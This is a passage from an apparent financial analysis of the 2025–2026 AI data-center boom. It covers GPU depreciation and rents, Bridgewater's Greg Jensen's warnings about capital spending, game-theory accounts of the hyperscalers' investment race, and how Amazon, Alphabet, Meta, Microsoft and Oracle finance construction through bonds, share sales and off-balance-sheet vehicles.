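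Chips still lose value eventually. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

The A100 chip has been on the market for six years, which is the useful life that the companies assume for servers in their accounts. Amazon's cloud business first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020. By September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Power and space cost about $0.40 an hour, so it still rents for about three times what it costs to run. In August, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029.

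Based on that history, the right depreciation rate is between Burry's and the companies'. If $100 billion of servers followed the A100's path, they would bring in about 67% of their six-year cash in the first three years. Depreciation in proportion to that cash would total $67 billion after three years, compared with $50 billion on the companies' schedule and $100 billion on a three-year schedule. The companies would be understating early depreciation by about $17 billion, only about a third of the $50 billion that a three-year life implies. The gap may be smaller, because $4.10 was a list price and large customers probably paid less.

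### How much of the rent comes from the shortage?

Old chips have held their value during a severe shortage of new ones. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that cloud providers were fully using Nvidia's chips and that supply would stay tight until at least the end of the company's 2028 financial year. Sarı's catalog data only partly fits her account. In early November, 10% of listings for the B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, were marked available, compared with 30% for the older H100.

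Expensive memory has also helped old chips keep their value. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some buyers delayed or abandoned new data centers, which left more customers competing for the hardware already installed. In September an H100 rented for about half as much as a Blackwell B200, which is surprisingly high given that Kress claimed a saving of up to 35-fold per token for Nvidia's newest systems. Some jobs gain much less from new chips, but many renters are probably taking H100s because they can't get anything better.

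The rents therefore refute the prediction that an H100 would be nearly worthless by its third year, but they don't show what a 2026 chip will earn in 2030, when the shortage may be over. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, could ease the shortage before then.

There were some signs of that in late November. SpaceX, which rents out computing power, cut its Blackwell price from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and Anthropic handed chips back, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh also expects US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips to free up capacity for American labs. But not all rents were falling. In the week to November 28, the B300's rent fell 5.7% to $10.85, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 and H100 and H200 rents also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If Blackwell rents keep falling, H100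 owners will have to cut theirs too, since renters won't pay half the price for a chip that does much less than half the work.

### How quickly a chip pays for itself

Zeoli calculated the income from an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Rented 70% of the time at short-term prices, it would bring in $32,500 after running costs in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. If it then earned $12,000 a year for three more years, the total would be $101,000, half of it from the first two years. Even if the chip had stopped working after three years, the owner would have made $65,000 on the $40,000 purchase.

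Most large customers, though, sign contracts at lower prices. Suppose the owner had rented the same chip on one-year contracts at the middle of SemiAnalysis's price ranges, with the customer paying for every hour. The chip would earn about $52,000 in its first three years and, at $2.35 an hour, about $51,000 in the next three. The six-year total is almost the same, but about half of it now comes from the last three years, which are the years in dispute.

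| H100 bought for $40,000 and rented on yearly contracts | Return per year, before tax |
|---|---|
| Worthless after three years | 16% |
| Three more years at $1.30 an hour, about what an A100 earns now | 29% |
| Three more years at $2.35 an hour | 39% |

These are good returns on chips bought early in the boom. A company that buys chips in 2026, during a memory shortage, pays more for them and may still be renting them out after the shortage ends.

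Because chips earn most when they are new, fast growth also makes AI computing look more profitable than it will be later. Zeoli calculates that when the number of installed chips grows by 75% a year, six-year straight-line depreciation takes up 29% of the cash they generate. When the number stops growing and the average chip gets older, depreciation takes up 40%. Margins would fall by about ten percentage points even if no chip failed and no company changed its accounting. This effect could explain some of the improvement Jassy reports in Amazon's AI margins.

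### When cheaper AI helps and when it hurts

Dubach notes that the price of processing a million tokens with a model like GPT-3 fell 280-fold, from about $20 in 2020 to about $0.07 by early 2026, or roughly a factor of three a year. The research institute Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell much faster, by a median of 50 times a year, but no price could keep falling at that rate for long. Meta expects to make its newest model, Muse, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, according to Fitzgerald.

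For the owner of an old chip, the cause of the fall in token prices matters as much as its size. Suppose a chip produces a million tokens an hour, which the owner sells for $4, and then the price falls to $0.40. If better software lets the same chip produce ten million tokens an hour, it still earns $4 an hour. If software raises its output only fivefold and the rest of the fall comes from better chips, it earns $2. If the whole fall comes from better chips, it earns $0.40, which just covers its running costs, so the owner makes nothing by keeping it on.

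Lower prices also raise demand, and total revenue grows if use rises by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price drops to a tenth and use grows to 15 times its earlier level, revenue rises 50%. But an individual chip can still earn less. In the $2 case, serving 15 times the demand takes the equivalent of three times as many old chips, so revenue per chip falls by half. A growing market may therefore not be enough to meet the payback condition, which applies to the equipment a company owns.

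So far, demand appears to be supporting the chips' value. Sevilla, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the computing capacity to produce them (*Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla, 2026). Token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions in 2026 (*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips, 2026). This is possible because software can increase the number of tokens a chip produces. If software doubles a chip's output while the price of a token falls by 40%, the chip earns 20% more per hour. Dubach suggested in February that owners might have only 18 months to earn their money back, but H100s still rent for well above their running costs four years after the chip's launch.

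### Chips waiting for power

Kress's remark about full use covers chips in service, but some chips don't yet have a data center to run in. Sterling describes Amazon emails from August about a process for receiving racks of Nvidia's GB300 systems before their data centers are ready. Amazon expected about $5 billion of racks to go through this process, with about $3 billion more each month. A spokesperson said that keeping hardware near its final site was routine.

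Amazon has not disclosed how many racks are waiting or for how long. If racks leave storage as fast as they arrive, at $3 billion a month, a $5 billion stock means a wait of less than two months, which is a minor problem. If the sites are late, the stock could pass $20 billion within five months. At a 10% cost of capital, leaving $5 billion of racks idle for six months costs $250 million in lost return. Unlike unused optical fiber, which keeps for decades, stored chips lose value with every new generation, and they miss months when they would have earned the highest rents. These losses do not appear as depreciation because the racks are not yet in service.

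The power problem could get worse. Morgan Stanley estimated that US data centers would be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, about 34% of what they need. The late deliveries that led Microsoft to cut its guidance in October also held its third-quarter spending to $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion.

A power shortage keeps new chips out of service, which supports the rents of those already running. But it also makes the electricity that old chips use more valuable, which gives owners a reason to replace them. Suppose a new chip needs three times the power of an A100 and rents for seven times as much. A site that can't get more electricity would then earn more than twice as much per unit of power by replacing its A100s, even though they still work and cover their running costs. The owner would have to buy the new chips and often refit the building, since they may need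 different power and cooling equipment, and that expense gives the owner some reason to keep the old ones.

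## What did Greg Jensen argue, and why do the companies keep spending?

Greg Jensen, a chief investment officer at the hedge fund Bridgewater, was already worried about shortages of power and equipment in December 2025. In that month's letter to the fund's institutional clients, *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*, he gave four reasons why the boom had become riskier, although he expected it to continue.

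### The December 2025 letter

Jensen began with physical constraints. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so AI could grow very fast while most of the growth was digital. More computing power requires chips, buildings and electricity, and their suppliers can't double output in a year even if customers have the money. Bridgewater's *How We're Processing the New Investment Regime*, a January 2026 letter from Jensen and his two fellow investment chiefs, predicted that such shortages would limit AI spending before a lack of demand did.

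The next danger was the need for outside capital. The big technology companies had paid for most of the early data centers from their own free cash flow, but Jensen thought exponential growth in capex would make continuing to do so impossible.

He also thought share prices offered less protection than before. A year earlier, most AI companies had looked cheap to him given their most likely future. By December, investors were paying for significant, though not exponential, further growth. He was still optimistic about much of the industry.

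His last reason was that the economy had come to depend on AI, which he credited with about a third of US growth in 2025. The danger is that only increases in capex add to growth. If capex rises from $410 billion to $650 billion, the extra $240 billion adds to growth that year, but if it then stays at $650 billion, it adds nothing the next year. The size of the effect is disputed, partly because imported chips add to US capex but not to US output. Market Realist reported that Prajakta Bhide, a strategist at MRB Partners, thought AI's effect on growth had yet to appear.

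Jensen named four ways the build-out could fail, none of which he considered the most likely outcome:

- The companies might be unable to raise enough money.
- A breakthrough in how computing power is supplied could make the new data centers obsolete.
- Progress in language models could stall until researchers found a different approach.
- Voters angry about AI and rising power bills could push governments into much stricter regulation, perhaps around the 2028 US election.

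A breakthrough in computing would help AI and its users but hurt companies that had just filled their data centers with older equipment. It would be the extreme case of the problem described earlier, in which better chips lower the price of tokens and old chips earn less.

### When outside money becomes unavoidable

Exponential growth is growth by a steady percentage, so each year's increase is larger than the last. Suppose a company has $100 billion of cash from operations, growing 15% a year, and $70 billion of capex, growing 60% a year. The four hyperscalers had roughly this ratio of capex to operating cash in 2025. If they meet their October guidance, their capex will grow even faster in 2026, by nearly 80%.

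| Year | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Left over ($ billion) | Share of capex that needs other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0% |
| 1 | 115 | 112 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 132 | 179 | −47 | 26% |
| 3 | 152 | 287 | −135 | 47% |
| 4 | 175 | 459 | −284 | 62% |

The company can pay for everything itself in year one but is $47 billion short in year two. With $50 billion of savings, it could wait until year three to raise money from lenders or shareholders, but it would then need well over $100 billion at once. Starting with half as much capex would delay the first shortfall by only about two years.

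A lower growth rate makes much more difference. In July, analysts' estimates implied that the four companies' capex would grow about 30% in 2027 from the 2026 guidance. If the company in the table slowed its capex growth to 30% after year one, its shortfall in year two would be $13 billion instead of $47 billion.

The table leaves out the cash that new data centers bring in once they open. That cash helps, but it can't support capex growth of 60% a year. A business that puts all its cash into new projects can't keep raising its investment faster than the yearly return on those projects. The small data center described earlier returns about 16% a year when revenue is strong, counting the building's remaining value. A company that owned only such centers could raise its capex by about 16% a year at most. To raise it faster, the company would need profits from an older business, such as search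 or retail, or outside funding.

A need for outside money is therefore weak evidence that an investment is bad, but it means the company can no longer decide alone how long to continue. Growth of 60% a year also can't continue indefinitely, because it would take spending from $650 billion to about $6.8 trillion in five years, more than a fifth of the present US economy.

### The February 2026 letter

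Jensen returned to the subject in *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, after the companies announced their 2026 plans. He expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $650 billion that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. He also expected the final figure to exceed current forecasts, because the companies had repeatedly spent more than analysts predicted and more than their own guidance.

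To help pay for it, the companies had sharply cut buybacks (purchases of their own shares). Jensen counted this as an indirect way of raising money from investors. A company that cancels a $10 billion buyback has the same cash as one that completes the buyback and then sells $10 billion of new shares. In both cases, shareholders have $10 billion less to invest elsewhere. Once buybacks reach zero, a company that needs more cash has to borrow, sell shares or spend its savings.

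Jensen still saw more demand for computing power than the hyperscalers could supply. AI labs kept releasing better models, and businesses were quickly adopting products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He thought that month's falls in some technology shares were normal for an investment boom.

Jensen was more concerned about what success would do to other industries. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they would earn enormous profits, and he thought some or most of those profits would come at the expense of other companies, such as software makers. An investor who owns shares in both an AI lab and a software company could therefore lose on the software company much of what they gain on the lab.

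### What Jensen thought about a bubble

Press reports made Jensen sound like both an optimist and a pessimist. In November 2025, cls.cn's *Bridgewater Exec Refutes Bubble Theory* reported on a podcast in which he said the world had not yet entered the speculative phase. Three months later, The Asia Business Daily's *World's Largest Hedge Fund on AI Boom* emphasized his warning about a more dangerous stage.

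Jensen had held much the same view since September 2024, when he set it out in Bridgewater's *Is an AI Bubble Ahead of Us or Behind Us?* (2024). He argued that the greatest bubbles need a transformational technology and favorable economic and monetary conditions, and that both were now present. He concluded that the bubble was ahead. Share prices were not yet excessive but would probably become so, which gives an investor who agrees a reason to buy now but be nervous later.

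In December 2025, Jensen wrote, "I still think the bubble is likely ahead of us," and saw a reasonable probability that it would arrive soon. In February he agreed with the companies that investing as fast as they could was "an absolute strategic necessity". He did not say that the investment would earn a high return. A company can be right to invest at a poor return if not investing would be worse.

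Bridgewater trades on its views, so it has a stake in the research it publishes. Each letter carries a notice that the firm may have a significant financial interest in the investments it discusses, and that its positions may differ from its conclusions. Jensen told Institutional Investor in January 2026 that conditions were "fertile ground for a potential bubble", and that Bridgewater saw opportunities in them because it had studied AI capital spending closely. A hedge fund can profit from a boom or its collapse, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

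### Ray Dalio's view

Ray Dalio founded Bridgewater, but he sold his last shares and left its board in 2025, according to 金融界, so he no longer speaks for the firm. He believes AI is already in a bubble. *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026) describes a video in which he explains that he also expects AI to be one of the greatest productivity-enhancing forces in the world. He says a great technology attracts too much investment and then too much debt, and the bust hurts many people even though the technology works.

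In October he called AI a classic bubble that was close to bursting, according to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026). He expects it to burst when investors need to turn paper wealth into cash, perhaps because of higher interest rates or a wealth tax. If a company has a billion shares and a few change hands at $100, its shares are worth $100 billion on paper. But the shareholders can't all sell at that price, because there aren't buyers with that much cash.

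Jensen and Dalio differ most over interest rates. Dalio thinks rising rates could burst the bubble. In December 2025, Jensen expected AI spending to be less sensitive than usual to interest rates and share prices. He thought that the people in charge believed enough investment would let them "control the universe", and that they would stop spending only if they lost that belief.

Both could be right, because Dalio is mainly talking about share prices and Jensen about capex. If the cost of capital rises from 9% to 11%, the present value of future cash from the small data center with strong revenue falls from about $124 million to $117 million. The data center costs $100 million, so it is still worth building. But a dollar of profit due in 20 years loses about 30% of its present value. Share prices that depend on distant profits could therefore fall a long way while construction continues.

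This works only while the companies can pay for most of the construction themselves. As they borrow more, their plans depend more on lenders, and Jensen's argument becomes more like Dalio's.

### Why each company builds

Bridgewater's January 2026 letter explained the spending race with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some industry leaders believed that the winners could make civilization-defining progress within two or three years, so they considered it unacceptable to fall even a few months behind. When one company spent more, the others had to follow.

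Imagine two companies that can each hold back or build. The table shows their yearly profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 and 10 | 0 and 14 |
| A builds | 14 and 0 | 4 and 4 |

If B holds back, A earns 14 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A earns 4 by building and nothing by holding back. A does better by building in both cases, and B faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had built.

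Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, defended his company's spending in similar terms in July 2024. "The risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," he said, in a remark Bridgewater quoted in its 2024 paper. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding and would spend billions of dollars too much. He still preferred that to being out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. His view is close to the example because he accepted that the companies might collectively waste money but still thought each had reason to build.

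The example also shows why investors may dislike a decision that makes sense for each company. Someone who owns shares in both, as most people with a US index fund do, gets 8 if both build but 20 if both hold back. Bridgewater expected some of the investment to prove uneconomic and wondered how much of the loss the winners could absorb. It also warned that fierce competition could reduce profit margins and pass more of the benefit to customers.

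### Dario Amodei on going bankrupt

The two-company example leaves out the risk of ruin. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained this risk in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. A lab has to arrange its computing power a year or more before it knows its revenue, so it could be right about AI and still go bankrupt because the revenue came a year later than expected. If a lab buys enough for $1 trillion of revenue and takes in only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing can save it from bankruptcy.

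Suppose a lab has $50 billion of revenue and doesn't know whether demand will double or grow fivefold next year. It spends $80 on computing power for every $100 of demand it can serve, and it has no other costs. The table shows its profit in each case.

| Profit in billions of dollars | Demand doubles | Demand grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Lab orders $80 billion of computing power | 20 | 20 |
| Lab orders $200 billion of computing power | −100 | 50 |

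If the lab thinks fivefold growth is 90% likely, the large order has an expected profit of $35 billion, compared with $20 billion for the small one. But the large order also has a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, which would bankrupt most labs. A lab that wants to survive may therefore choose the small order. A hyperscaler with a large advertising or retail business could absorb the same loss, so it can risk the large order.

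Buying computing power cautiously can also be expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, far more growth than in even the fast case. It had to rent $5.0 billion of expensive computing power at short notice. By November it had $895.4 billion of long-term commitments, so Amodei's argument is mainly about how much to buy at once.

### Where the two-company example fails

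The companies might not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the market is large enough for two builders to earn 12 each, both should build, and their shareholders should be pleased. The evidence from 2026 fits this case better than the original numbers. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all grew faster as the year went on, and AWS and Google Cloud had operating margins above 35%. If they had mainly been taking customers from one another, at least one would probably have slowed down.

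But they achieved this during a shortage, when almost any new data center fills quickly. A profit of 4 each could still be right for a later year, when supply has caught up and the companies have to cut prices to keep their servers busy.

The example also assumes that if one company holds back, the other earns more by building than by holding back too. Suppose instead that a lone builder earns only 8, because AI is expensive to develop and customers are slow to adopt it. Neither company then wants to build first, since each earns 10 if both hold back. But if one builds, the other has to follow, because it earns 4 by building and nothing by holding back. Bridgewater claims that one company's spending compels the others to spend. This version fits that claim better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company builds regardless of what its rival does.

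How the race could end depends on which version is right. In the original example, A keeps building even if B stops. If a lone builder earns only 8, A has a reason to stop as soon as B does, so if one large company cut back, the others could quickly follow. That would help the companies' profits but hurt their suppliers and an economy that depends on their capital spending.

A company that holds back may also earn more than 0, because it can rent computing power or use someone else's models. If it can earn 6 that way, it should let its rival build alone, since building too would earn it only 4. Apple is the nearest example. When Bridgewater's 2024 paper described the arms race, Apple relied on models from OpenAI and others, and analysts had not raised their forecasts of its capital spending as they had for the big spenders. But Apple sells phones, while a cloud company that stopped adding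 computing power would have much less to sell.

Companies that face the same choice every quarter could in principle learn to hold back on building, each ready to build if the other does. An explicit agreement to limit capacity would break antitrust law, and an unspoken one works only if both companies care enough about future profits. A company that expects someone to win within three years has little reason to hold back.

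### What Jensen said later in 2026

In 2024 Jensen guessed that in about 18 months a start-up with few employees and many AI agents would crush an established company outside technology, and that the shock would set off panic investment in nearly every industry. He called this the "Barnes & Noble moment", after the bookseller that Amazon threatened in the 1990s. In spring 2026, Bridgewater's *The Accelerating Resource Grabs in AI and Modern Mercantilism* said the moment had come. It cited the latest version of Claude Code, which had made investors worry about software companies.

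By July, Bridgewater was paying more attention to how the expansion was financed. Its *From Our CIOs* (2026) argued that the expansion could survive higher interest rates or a moderate fall in share prices, but depended on investors' willingness to fund it. Disappointing scientific progress could also hurt it, as could regulation that made returns lower or less predictable.

The same month, Jensen (2026) warned in *A Critical Time for AI* that the labs were about to face a capital crunch. He thought regulation, customers' difficulties in adopting AI and cheaper models threatened their revenue growth, although he noted that AI's capabilities were still advancing. These problems could reinforce one another because labs raise money by pointing to their growth. If cheaper rivals slow a lab's growth, it needs more from investors just as they become less willing to provide it.

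Jensen estimated that the AI industry would need about $643 billion in capital in 2026 and possibly $1 trillion in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *桥水：AI明年需要1万亿美元，OpenAI现金年初耗尽*. The 2026 figure is probably total investment rather than outside money alone, since the four largest hyperscalers together still had positive free cash flow. He also thought OpenAI might need new funding in early 2027.

By September, Jensen was much less interested in owning the companies that supply the AI buildout. 华尔街见闻, citing The Information, reported that he said investing in AI infrastructure had been a great trade two years earlier, but prices now reflected most of the gains. Bridgewater kept only a small position and preferred to bet on which companies AI would help or harm. Jensen still thought investors slightly underestimated how much would be built in 2028, barring a serious disruption.

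That is a clear change from 2024, when he thought AI shares were cheap, but he is not saying they are overpriced. If prices fully reflect likely future profits, new buyers can still expect an ordinary return.

He was also campaigning for regulation by then. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) described a proposed 35% tax on AI use, which Bridgewater thought could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens. Companies with more than about 5% of US or global AI computing capacity would face closer supervision, like the largest banks.

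The tax could greatly reduce the return on data centers. Suppose it applied to the small data center with strong revenue, and customers still paid $35 million in total. The owner would keep about $26 million, and its return on invested capital would fall from 12% to under 5%. The loss would be smaller if customers paid more or AI developers absorbed part of the tax. Jensen's proposal was the kind of policy that Bridgewater's July letter listed among the dangers to AI capex. Observers quoted in the press pointed out that Bridgewater could still gain if the policy helped AI spread more smoothly and with less opposition.

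### Which expectations have come true

| Jensen's expectation | Date | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex will exceed forecasts | February 2026 | The four companies' guidance reached about $730 billion |
| Growth will need outside capital | December 2025 | The four companies' combined free cash flow fell 70%, and Amazon's turned negative |
| Physical shortages will hold back construction | December 2025 | Late deliveries of capacity reduced Microsoft's 2026 spending |
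| Nearly every industry will start investing heavily | September 2024 | Businesses use far more AI, but a few companies still do most of the building |
| The labs' revenue growth may slow | July 2026 | Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months |
| The labs will face a capital crunch | July 2026 | Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit; OpenAI still relied on investors |

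Jensen's best forecasts were about the amount of spending. In September 2024, Bridgewater cited forecasts that six large technology companies would be spending a little over $250 billion a year by 2026. Just four of them now expect to spend almost three times as much. Jensen's account of the race explains why the boom continued even though the sums already looked absurd. But his letters gave no figure for the return the companies would earn on that spending.

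He has also been right so far that falling share prices wouldn't stop the companies. Alphabet kept its higher capex range in October even though its shares fell in July. This is a mild test, because Alphabet still had a very profitable search business and could pay for much of the work itself. A lab that depends on new investors would find a large fall in share prices much harder to ignore.

Jensen and Sekhon (2025), in *Google's Gemini 3 Means AI's "Resource Grab" Phase Is On*, expected OpenAI to be able to raise the money it needed in the near future. They argued that Nvidia was in effect backing it, because Google's own chips threatened Nvidia's business and Nvidia needed strong customers elsewhere. The forecast has held up better than this reasoning, since Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment fell through and OpenAI has carried on without it. OpenAI will have to ask investors for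 more money in early 2027 if Jensen's estimate of its cash is right.

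## Where does the money come from, and who would bear the losses?

In December 2025, Jensen expected capex to outgrow the big technology companies' own cash, and within a year it had. In February 2026, Wall Street forecasts implied that hyperscalers would spend about 92% of that year's cash from operations on capex, a higher share than during the dot-com boom. *AI Overdrive* (Cingari, 2026) attributes the 92% figure to Goldman Sachs analysts. The forecasts put capex at $667 billion, which implies about $725 billion of cash from operations. By October, capex guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone totaled about $730 billion.

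In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projected that capex by these four and Oracle would exceed $800 billion in 2026 and surpass their combined cash from operations for the first time. In the Israeli newspaper Globes, Padova (2026) reported that the five had spent $557 billion between January and the start of November, more than their businesses had brought in (*הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*).

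### Using up the companies' own cash

Share buybacks were the easiest thing to cut. Hyperscalers spent about 43% of their cash flow on them at the start of 2023, but that had fallen to 16% by February 2026. Richter counted $149 billion of buybacks by the five companies in 2021 and $12.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest quarterly total since early 2018. That pace equals about $50 billion a year, so the companies had already made two-thirds of the saving possible from 2021 levels before the 2026 plans began. Amazon has bought back no shares since 2022, and Alphabet has now stopped too.

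Free cash flow fell next. The four largest companies together had $209 billion of it in the 12 months to September 2025 and $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. The 12-month total was still $151 billion in June, according to Fitzgerald, so the third quarter of 2026 was about $88 billion lower than the third quarter of 2025, which it replaced in the total. Free cash flow averaged about $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so the four companies together probably had negative free cash flow of roughly $36 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

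Amazon accounted for most of that, with a shortfall of about $35 billion. Alphabet's was $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European Commission fine and stockpiled its own AI chips to sell. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow was also negative and that its shares fell 7% after it released its results. Only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow.

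The five companies also held about $446 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, by Richter's figures. That could make up for a large shortfall in one bad year, but it is a small fraction of the roughly $10.3 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimated US data centers would require between 2025 and 2032. The five companies' cash from operations was $575 billion in 2025. If it grew by 15% a year and they spent all of it on US data centers, they would cover about $7.9 trillion. Other companies will build some of the data centers, but most of those companies have far less cash of their own.

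### Bonds and new shares

A corporate bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company pays a fixed rate of interest, called the coupon, and returns the principal at the end of the term. In February 2026 Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds, and investors placed orders for $129 billion. Alphabet was preparing a $15 billion sale that month and has since sold a 100-year bond.

According to *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026), Meta, which had never issued a bond before August 2022, owed bondholders about $109 billion by November 2026. That month it completed its first bond sale in euros, borrowing €9 billion in six parts at rates from 4.3% for debt due in 2031 to 6.4% for debt due in 2065. The interest comes to about €480 million a year, a small fraction of the $115 billion in cash Meta's operations generated in 2025.

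Over half of Meta's €9 billion in bonds falls due in 2038 or later. Meta owes only interest until the bonds mature, so it won't have to find new lenders in a bad year before then. But the bonds will also outlast the servers they pay for, since Meta will have replaced servers with a six-year life about six times by 2065.

The companies have also begun to sell shares. Alphabet has raised $84.75 billion this way and Meta $37.5 billion, with preparations for up to $60 billion more. Oracle announced in February that it would sell $20 billion "at the market", meaning gradually and at the going price. These sales total about $142 billion, almost exactly what the group spent on buybacks in 2021, the peak year.

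Selling shares had become expensive for Oracle because its share price had fallen 58% in five months. Raising $1 billion took about 2.4 times as many new shares as it would have in September. But shareholders have no right to repayment and absorb losses before lenders do, so a company that pays for data centers with new shares is less likely to default than one that borrows the same amount.

### A data center that belongs to someone else

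A company can also have someone else borrow the money. A separate company called Beignet sold $27 billion of bonds to pay for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the project and outside investors own the rest. Meta will lease the site from 2029, and its rent will cover the interest on the bonds.

Investors lent to Beignet because Meta backs it. Meta bears the risk of construction problems, and if it leaves the data center early, it must cover any shortfall between the sale price and what Beignet still owes. For example, if Beignet still owed bondholders $25 billion and the data center sold for $15 billion, Meta would pay the remaining $10 billion.

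The $27 billion does not appear as debt in Meta's accounts. A company includes another company's debts in its own accounts only if it controls that company, and Meta treats the project as a minority stake. Meta has also recorded nothing for the guarantee, because it considers itself unlikely to have to pay.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements change the risk rather than eliminate it, because a separate company can carry much more debt than a hyperscaler would. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and loses 30% of its value. If the hyperscaler bought it with its own cash, its shareholders lose $30 million and nobody defaults. If a separate company bought it with $20 million from investors and $80 million of debt, the investors lose all $20 million and the lenders lose $10 million. A guarantee from the hyperscaler would shift the lenders' $10 million loss to the hyperscaler.

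In private credit, an investment fund or insurer lends directly to a company on terms they negotiate. The borrower may get its money faster and keep its finances confidential, and the lender usually gets a higher rate and first claim on particular assets, such as servers or customer contracts. The ban on CoreWeave selling its GPU servers in the ordinary course of business is the kind of condition that protects such a claim. These loans rarely trade, so outsiders have no daily price to show them that a borrower is in trouble.

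Lending to individual projects grew quickly even before the 2026 plans. UBS counted $125 billion of financing deals for AI data centers and related projects in the first 11 months of 2025, up from $15 billion a year earlier (Reuters, *AI boom entering "dangerous" phase as Big Tech taps external capital*).

### Three trillion dollars of promises

The largest obligations are contracts for things the companies haven't received yet. The US Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of these obligations at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the total from the companies' own filings in *How to Read an AI Headline*.

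| Obligation, around June 2026 | Total ($ billion) | Largest company's share ($ billion) | When it enters the accounts as a liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not begun | 1,140 | Microsoft, 329 | When the landlord hands over the building |
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1,930 | Alphabet, 707 | When the goods or services arrive |
| Guarantees for other companies | 115 | Alphabet, 51 | Generally when the company expects to have to pay |

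Alphabet's purchase commitments had reached $924 billion by the end of September. That was over $200 billion more than three months earlier, if Alphabet measured both figures in the same way.

Most of the $3 trillion is less alarming than debt. The total adds up payments due over decades without discounting them. If the companies paid the $1.14 trillion of leases evenly over 15 years, starting now, the present value at 6% would be about $740 billion. The companies also get chips, electricity or the use of a building in return. Many of these purchases will count as capex when the equipment arrives, so adding the $3 trillion to forecasts of future capex would count some spending twice.

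Some of the maximums also overlap. For the Louisiana data center, Meta's filing includes both the rent and the guarantee of the building's value, although Meta would owe much of the guarantee only if it stopped renting.

The contracts are more dangerous in other ways, because they limit the companies' freedom to cut back and because developers use the signed leases to borrow money for construction. A future lease expense for Microsoft may therefore already support a developer's debt.

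Guarantees are about 4% of the total, but they grew sharply just after the period the table covers. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio, which the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia has to pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay its rent, and the maximum falls over 20 years. This contract nearly doubled the seven companies' guarantees, to $220 billion. Nvidia would probably have to pay when weak demand for AI was also reducing its chip sales.

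### How much has the industry borrowed?

Debt sales for what the Fed calls advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the $130 billion in all of 2023. That total is consistent with a speech by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who said AI-linked borrowing was on course to exceed $800 billion for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Michael Barr, another Fed official, also cited $800 billion, but as the total debt the seven companies would have on their balance sheets by the end of the year.

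The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe). The Fed's estimate is much higher, with advanced computing making up about 31% of such bonds, up from less than 6% in 2023. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the Bank of England counts only hyperscalers and compares them with a market of about $3.8 trillion, while the Fed includes other technology companies and leaves out bonds issued by banks and other financial firms.

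Lenders as a whole are not charging much extra for risk. The usual measure is the credit spread, which is the difference between the interest rates on a company's bond and a government bond of the same length. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Fed found corporate bond spreads were still below their long-run median. Spreads for investment-grade companies had hardly changed since the Fed's previous report, and those for riskier companies had widened slightly.

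Interest rates on government bonds had risen significantly, though, and companies' borrowing costs rise with them. AI may be partly responsible. The Bank of England thought the industry needed so much money that it might be raising real interest rates worldwide, which would also make borrowing more expensive for governments, households and other businesses.

### Which borrowers are safest?

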